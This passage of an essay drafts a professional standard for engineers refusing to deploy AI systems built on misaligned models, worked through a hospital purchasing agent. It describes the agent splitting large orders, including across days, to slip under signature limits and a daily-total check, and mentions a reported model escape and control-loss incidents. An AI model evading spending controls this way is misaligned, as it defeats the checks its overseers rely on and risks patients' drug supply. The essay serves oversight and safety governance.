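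The duty to patients carries over much more easily. An engineer who refuses to approve the purchasing agent should hand over her test results and help keep manual ordering going. If nurses already depend on a triage tool, she should not switch it off mid-shift before making sure they can manage without it, unless leaving it on is more dangerous.

Medicine has a separate practice for disagreements of professional judgement. A British doctor need not provide a treatment she believes would not serve the patient's clinical needs, even if the patient asks for it. She should explain why and tell the patient about the option of a second opinion. This practice protects patients from both mistaken treatment and mistaken refusal, if the second doctor examines the patient and reaches her own conclusion.

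That is a better precedent for handling objections to a misaligned model. A second engineer could rerun the order-splitting tests and then support the refusal, reject it or suggest limits. She would need the first engineer's evidence and enough time, and her manager must not have chosen her because she was likely to agree. The hospital has only three engineers qualified to sign, and they work closely together, so it may have to ask someone from another hospital group and give her access to its purchasing records.

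## What a standard for refusing AI deployment would contain

No professional society or standards body appears to have published a standard for refusing to deploy a system built on a misaligned model. The closest text may be a manifesto from the AI Craftspeople Guild, which says software professionals have a "right and duty" to refuse unsafe or unverifiable AI systems. A declaration like this doesn't specify who should receive the hospital engineer's refusal or what should happen afterwards. Anyone writing a standard would have to adapt rules made for related decisions, as the draft clauses below do.

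### What existing frameworks supply

NIST's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when its risks are unacceptable. *Manage*, part of the framework's companion playbook, treats deployment as an explicit decision in which an organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. The playbook also suggests telling downstream organisations about the remaining risks, monitoring pretrained models from other companies, and retiring any whose risks exceed the organisation's tolerance.

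These suggestions fit the hospital's position because they cover companies that build on other people's models. But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and NIST describes the playbook as voluntary and "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full. An engineer can cite the playbook to show that not deploying is a normal outcome, but that won't settle a disagreement with her manager. NIST is revising the framework, so its provisions may change.

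ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, adds an outside check because accredited auditors can certify compliance. One of its controls is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI, and the accompanying guidance includes protection from reprisals and a timely response. The standard doesn't establish whether an engineer who reports a fault may also withhold approval. Other controls cover suppliers and the requirements a system must meet before deployment. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Certification covers how the organisation manages AI, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach.

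Safety cases address that question more directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes them as reports that use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For the purchasing agent, managers might claim that no more than four harmful glove orders a month will reach suppliers. They would argue that outside software holds split orders, and offer the results of a parallel run as evidence.

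Clymer (2024) sorts the arguments in a safety case by what they rely on. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it will behave well even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The hospital can rely on outside controls when the agent orders gloves, but if the agent orders scarce drugs on its own, managers have to argue that it will behave well, and evidence of misalignment undermines that argument. Clymer also recommends that reviewers consider a "risk case", the argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and a well-reasoned refusal is a short version of one.

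Safety cases for AI are still immature. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the experience of older safety-critical industries to argue that the foundations of AI safety cases need rethinking. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even so, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

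According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to deployment, whether at OpenAI or at a hospital. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later described a safety review before each new stage, including external release. That review might give the hospital a better model, but it wouldn't cover the hospital's spending limits or reserve stock.

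### Approving and refusing

> **Clause 1.** The engineer may approve a use only when she has the model's version, the provider's documentation, a list of the system's permissions, test results for the finished system, and a promise of notice before the model changes. If something is missing, she may still approve a use if the missing item could not change her decision.

This clause prevents signatures that imply a check was done when it wasn't. NIST's playbook lists sparse documentation and an inconsistent release schedule among the warning signs in a supplier's product, and an engineer can spot both before testing the product.

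A standard should require the organisation to state the highest failure rate it can tolerate, r, rather than set the same number of tests for every system. By the rule derived earlier, the engineer then needs about 3/r independent tests without a failure. At the agent's usual workload, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 takes a little over two days of parallel running, and 1 in 10,000 takes about three weeks. Managers who find three weeks too long would have to say openly that they accept a higher failure rate.

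> **Clause 2.** The engineer approves with conditions if tested limits would keep the remaining harm small and reversible. She may refuse if she has a specific, unresolved reason to expect more than trivial harm and no lesser measure she knows will work. She must refuse if the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, she reasonably believes the fault exists or cannot test for it, and no adequate lesser measure is in place. She must not refuse outright if doing so would leave the people affected clearly worse off.

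These grounds follow the conditions for justified refusal set out earlier. They prevent an engineer from rejecting a sound system out of general distrust, and a manager from dismissing a fault in drug ordering as a matter of preference. The organisation should write down its thresholds before testing starts, since people may find reasons to relax them after a disappointing result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records similar advance commitments by AI laboratories to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready.

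> **Clause 3.** The engineer records her decision in writing, along with the fault, her evidence, the uses affected, and the facts that would change her mind. She states whether she objects on professional grounds, grounds of conscience, or both.

Without such a record, managers can misreport an objection or forget it, as happened before the Challenger launch decision. A US defence toolkit from Tradewind AI already has project teams write "statements of concern" and reassess them at a later stage. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain how it happened. The engineer could write a one-page pre-mortem describing how a ward runs out of a drug because the agent split an order and the second half never arrived.

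### Answering a refusal

> **Clause 4.** The responsible manager replies in writing within five working days and either accepts the refusal or answers the reasons given for it. The system does not go live while a reply is overdue.

A manager can otherwise defeat a refusal by ignoring it until the launch date. OpenAI also makes pausing the default, but on a much shorter timescale. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A purchasing agent that hasn't launched can wait for days, but once it is running, the hospital needs the faster stopping rule described earlier.

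> **Clause 5.** If the manager disputes the refusal, a qualified reviewer who does not report to anyone responsible for the product examines it within ten working days. The reviewer may rerun tests and speak to any employee without the product managers' permission. If the reviewer upholds a mandatory refusal, the company may not deploy the system for that use until the facts change. Otherwise, a senior executive may overrule the engineer in writing.

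A mandatory refusal therefore takes two people to enforce, an engineer who presents evidence of a fault and a reviewer who judges whether that evidence holds up. The reviewer doesn't have to find the fault independently. If the standard required two engineers to do so, a group of three engineers would miss half of faulty systems, by the earlier calculation.

Independence is hard to arrange even in a rich laboratory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations. In July 2026 OpenAI also placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Its chief research officer argued that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions.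 That may well make safety staff better informed, but staff who report to someone also responsible for research are still inside the chain of command.

OpenAI's outside assessors are more independent but less free to investigate. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. An outside researcher also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such assessments exist yet. The hospital's reviewer should not be limited to a list of approved colleagues. Another of Apollo's terms is worth copying. According to thezvi, OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information,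 but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

> **Clause 6.** Anyone managers later ask to approve the same use, including contractors and outside vendors, must read the refusal and answer each of its reasons in writing before signing.

This addresses quiet reassignment. The hospital can still give the form to a colleague, but the colleague has to explain why 14 split orders out of 60 are acceptable, or what has changed since. A colleague who has good evidence for agreeing with managers should need perhaps an hour to explain.

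### Limiting the side effects

> **Clause 7.** The engineer hands over her tests, her list of known faults and any safeguard she has built. She does not switch off a system that people depend on until they have another way to work, unless leaving it on is more dangerous.

A refusal shouldn't cause the harm it was meant to prevent, for instance by removing the checker along with the person who wrote it. NIST's playbook also suggests keeping backup systems, preserving records for later investigation, and setting criteria for bringing a repaired system back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from July 2026. The company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.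 The hospital could not have retrained the model, but it could have followed the other steps.

> **Clause 8.** The organisation reports the fault to the provider within five working days. The report includes the model's version and steps to reproduce the fault, but no patient data or negotiated prices. The provider acknowledges the report and says whether it can reproduce the fault.

A provider can't repair a fault it doesn't know about, and other hospitals may be using the same model. The clause also protects the engineer by setting out in advance what she may send, and to whom. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, complained of lacking that certainty. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if normal conduct could become grounds for sudden dismissal within a month, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI maintains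 that they broke clear policies, but a written list of permitted disclosures would have given both sides a text to cite.

> **Clause 9.** The employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise an engineer for a good-faith refusal, even if the reviewer finds she was wrong. It may move her to equivalent work at the same pay.

The law often protects an engineer who reports a problem but not one who refuses to deploy the system, so the employer has to promise that protection itself. The promise should cover honest mistakes, because an engineer can't know beforehand whether a reviewer will agree with her. If she keeps her job only when she turns out to be right, she will refuse only when the case is obvious, and in those cases managers would probably have listened anyway.

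> **Clause 10.** An engineer who invents evidence, hides a personal interest or uses a refusal to obtain something unrelated faces ordinary discipline. So does a manager who conceals evidence or threatens someone to get a signature. A person outside the product's chain of command decides whether either acted in bad faith.

Without this clause, managers would have good reason to resist the protection in clause 9. The definition is narrow because an employer could otherwise call any inconvenient refusal dishonest. Repeated carelessness isn't bad faith, but after looking at several of an engineer's refusals together, the reviewer may find reason for more training or for taking approvals away from her.

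### The purchasing agent from request to outcome

Suppose the hospital group has adopted these clauses, and managers want the agent to start ordering both routine goods and scarce drugs on 1 March 2027. They say they can tolerate up to four harmful orders of routine goods a month, because reserve stock would cover them.

| Date | Action | Document | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
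| 4 January | Managers ask for approval | Deployment request | A request for routine goods alone, which would have needed no refusal |
| 11 January | The engineer returns the request because nobody has promised notice of model changes; the provider agrees to 30 days' notice | Information checklist | If the provider had declined, she would have approved only a dated version |
| 18–22 January | She gives the agent 60 orders above the signature limit and it splits 14; with clearer instructions it splits 9 | Test log | No splits in several hundred such orders |
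| 25 January | She approves routine goods on condition that software totals each supplier's daily orders, and refuses unsupervised drug orders | Decision record; report to the provider | Proof that a configuration error caused the splitting |
| 1 February | Managers accept her condition but dispute the refusal | Management reply | An offer to have a pharmacist check every drug order |
| 2–9 February | An engineer from another hospital group tries 60 new orders, finds 13 splits and upholds the refusal | Review report | Failure to reproduce the splitting |
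| 11 February–5 March | The agent handles about 30,000 routine tasks without placing orders, and no harmful order gets past the software | Parallel-run log | Even one harmful order, which would have meant more testing |
| 8 March | The agent goes live for routine goods, a week late | Conditional approval | Managers removing the software or the reserve stock |

The review caused the week's delay. In four of the 13 splits, the agent spread an order over two days, so the daily total never passed the limit. The hospital changed the software to add up seven days of orders, and then had to begin the parallel run with the new version. Managers might resent the delay, but without the review they would have launched with a safeguard the agent could evade.

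For scarce drugs, the agent now drafts orders and a pharmacist checks each one against the stock records. The engineer would reconsider her refusal if the provider repaired the model and the agent then passed long tests on drug orders, or if the hospital built up enough reserve stock to cover a missed delivery. She would also have to reconsider if staff ordering by hand turned out to miss more drugs than the agent would.

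Suppose instead that on 2 February the manager had skipped the review and asked a colleague to sign. The colleague would have had to answer the refusal in writing, with copies of both test logs. If he wrote only that the provider is reputable, an auditor could see that he had not addressed any of her reasons.

The conditional approval lapses if managers add drugs to the goods it covers or the provider replaces the model.

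### A two-person firm

Suppose two partners sell a similar agent to dental practices. Neither reports to anyone, so if one refuses to deploy it, the other is both the manager who must reply and the only person who could take over the work. They would need to agree in advance on an outside reviewer, perhaps an engineer at another small firm whose disputes they would review in return. Until the reviewer answers, they would restrict the agent to orders that a customer can cancel.

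They also can't afford a three-week parallel run for every product. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most capable ones, begins with low-cost evaluations. The partners could start with about 70 tempting orders, which the earlier calculation showed would be enough to reveal a common fault. If they found one, they would have to test further or drop the feature. They could keep their records in a shared document. But they should give customers a copy of any refusal they later overrule, since nobody inside the firm can hold them to the clauses.

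Protection from retaliation matters little between equal partners. But if one person is an employee or a contractor, the agreement should guarantee payment for work already done and perhaps a month's pay after a good-faith refusal.

### An engineer inside a laboratory

A product engineer at a laboratory would notify the colleagues who trained the model and can retrain it, rather than an outside provider. Those colleagues may also need to find out where else the model has been used. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, for example where it generated training data or scored another model's answers. This matters because, in the subliminal learning experiments, training on a misaligned model's outputs could make another model misaligned even when the outputs looked harmless, if both models shared the same base model.

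Deadlines would also be much shorter. OpenAI can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Deciding when to resume takes longer. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the escape of 20 September.

A large laboratory also has many more people who might object. A single refusal should therefore pause the release for review, and a second, independent refusal should send the question to the board. OpenAI's proposal gives vetoes over training runs only to senior people. Zvi would extend them to the board and to members of the technical staff, to avoid concentrating them at one level of management. Giving technical staff the power to pause a release seems right, because those who work with a model every day may see faults that executives don't. Giving them a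 permanent veto is harder to defend, because among many engineers at least one will often be wrong.

### Objections to the draft

Organisations could complete all the paperwork a standard requires and still deploy dangerous systems. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, not long after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. The main contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

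A refusal procedure could fail in the same way if reviewers only read what managers gave them, so the draft lets reviewers rerun tests and includes a question for engineers about what evidence would change their minds. An auditor could also repeat the tests for a few randomly chosen approvals. Counting refusals wouldn't help much, since an organisation may have none because its systems are excellent or because its engineers are afraid to refuse.

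Excessive refusal is less dangerous than it looks if a mistaken objection leads to review rather than cancellation. In the earlier calculation, three engineers between them objected to about 14% of sound systems. The reply and review take at most 15 working days, so the average delay for a sound system is at most about two working days (0.14 × 15). With ten engineers, the average delay would be up to about six days, which is another reason for large employers to require a preliminary check before starting a full review.

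The objection about junior staff is more troubling, because after an accident managers could point to the engineer's signature and say that she had every opportunity to refuse. NIST calls deciding whether AI is appropriate for a purpose a "joint responsibility" of everyone involved, which could let senior people pass the blame down. The draft should therefore have the engineer sign only for facts she has checked, and have the executive who accepts the remaining risk sign separately for that. The employer should also cover her legal costs unless she acted dishonestly. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a training run are similarly held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

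Fixed costs favour large companies. If testing and review cost $10,000, that is 0.1% of a $10 million project but 20% of a $50,000 one. Scaling the tests to the possible harm helps a small firm that makes a booking tool, because it would need less testing. A small firm that wants its agent to order scarce drugs would still face a heavy burden, and probably should, because its mistakes could harm patients as much as a large company's.

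Competitors who ignore the rule are a greater problem for AI laboratories than for hospitals. A hospital group that launches a week late loses a week's savings, while a laboratory that launches late may lose customers to a rival's newer model. The firm selling to dental practices falls in between. It might lose a sale to a competitor that never tests for order-splitting, unless its customers ask both companies for the same test results.

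### How to enforce it

Every clause depends on somebody being able to impose a cost when an organisation ignores it.

| Means | Who enforces it | Cost of a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A licensing board | The engineer may lose the right to practise | Reaches the engineer more easily than her employer |
| Contract | Either party, in court | Damages or a cancelled agreement | The weaker party may have to accept poor terms |
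| Insurance | The insurer | A higher premium or a rejected claim | Little data for setting prices |
| Procurement | The buyer | A lost sale | Affects only suppliers who need that buyer |
| Statute | A regulator or court | Fines, or reinstatement of the engineer | Slow to pass, and may cover only the largest developers |

Sharma (2025) argues that AI engineers should be licensed. They would have to train, qualify, and follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines, and could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. A licence would strengthen clause 6, because every possible successor would have the same duties. Some licensed engineers are already adapting their practice, and OSPE (2026), a guide for professional engineers in Ontario, discusses keeping a "human in the loop" for professional sign-off. But a licensing board would still have to decide what an applied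 engineer can fairly sign for. In an older case about computer-aided drawings, NSPE's ethics board allowed engineers to seal work by people under them, but that doesn't help engineers deploying a model trained elsewhere.

Contracts are the quickest route because the hospital can put the reply deadline, the review and the protection from retaliation into its own employment terms without waiting for anyone. It can also ask the provider to promise notice of changes and an answer to fault reports, though a small customer may not get either. An engineer who signs these terms should check that she can enforce them herself, since a staff policy that the employer can change at any time may give her no legal claim.

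Insurers could offer discounts to hospitals that follow the clauses if the insurers knew how much the clauses reduced risk. Suppose a serious purchasing failure would cost the insurer $2 million, and following the clauses cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The expected saving would be 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000, which is the largest yearly discount the insurer could afford. No one has the data to establish those probabilities yet. Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk at all, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

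Hospitals could buy jointly to influence providers that a single hospital can't. If 50 hospital groups agreed to buy only from companies that give notice of model changes and answer fault reports, a provider would have a commercial reason to do both. The groups could also require ISO 42001 certification from vendors and add this procedure to that requirement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to Zvi. That body could write the providers' obligations, but its founders are all providers, so customers would need their own representatives to make sure the obligations include notifying downstream engineers.

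Of these, only a statute binds companies that reject the standard. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules would probably cover the most capable models but not a hospital's purchasing procedure. Lawsuits can cover more, but they usually come after something has gone wrong. California's case against OpenAI, for example, concerns 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

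For the hospital, employment terms and joint purchasing are the sensible place to start, because the details of testing and review will need frequent changes and a legislature would be slow to make them. Legislators could concentrate on protecting good-faith refusals and requiring providers to tell customers when they change the model or confirm a fault, since these are the terms an engineer or a small customer is least able to negotiate.
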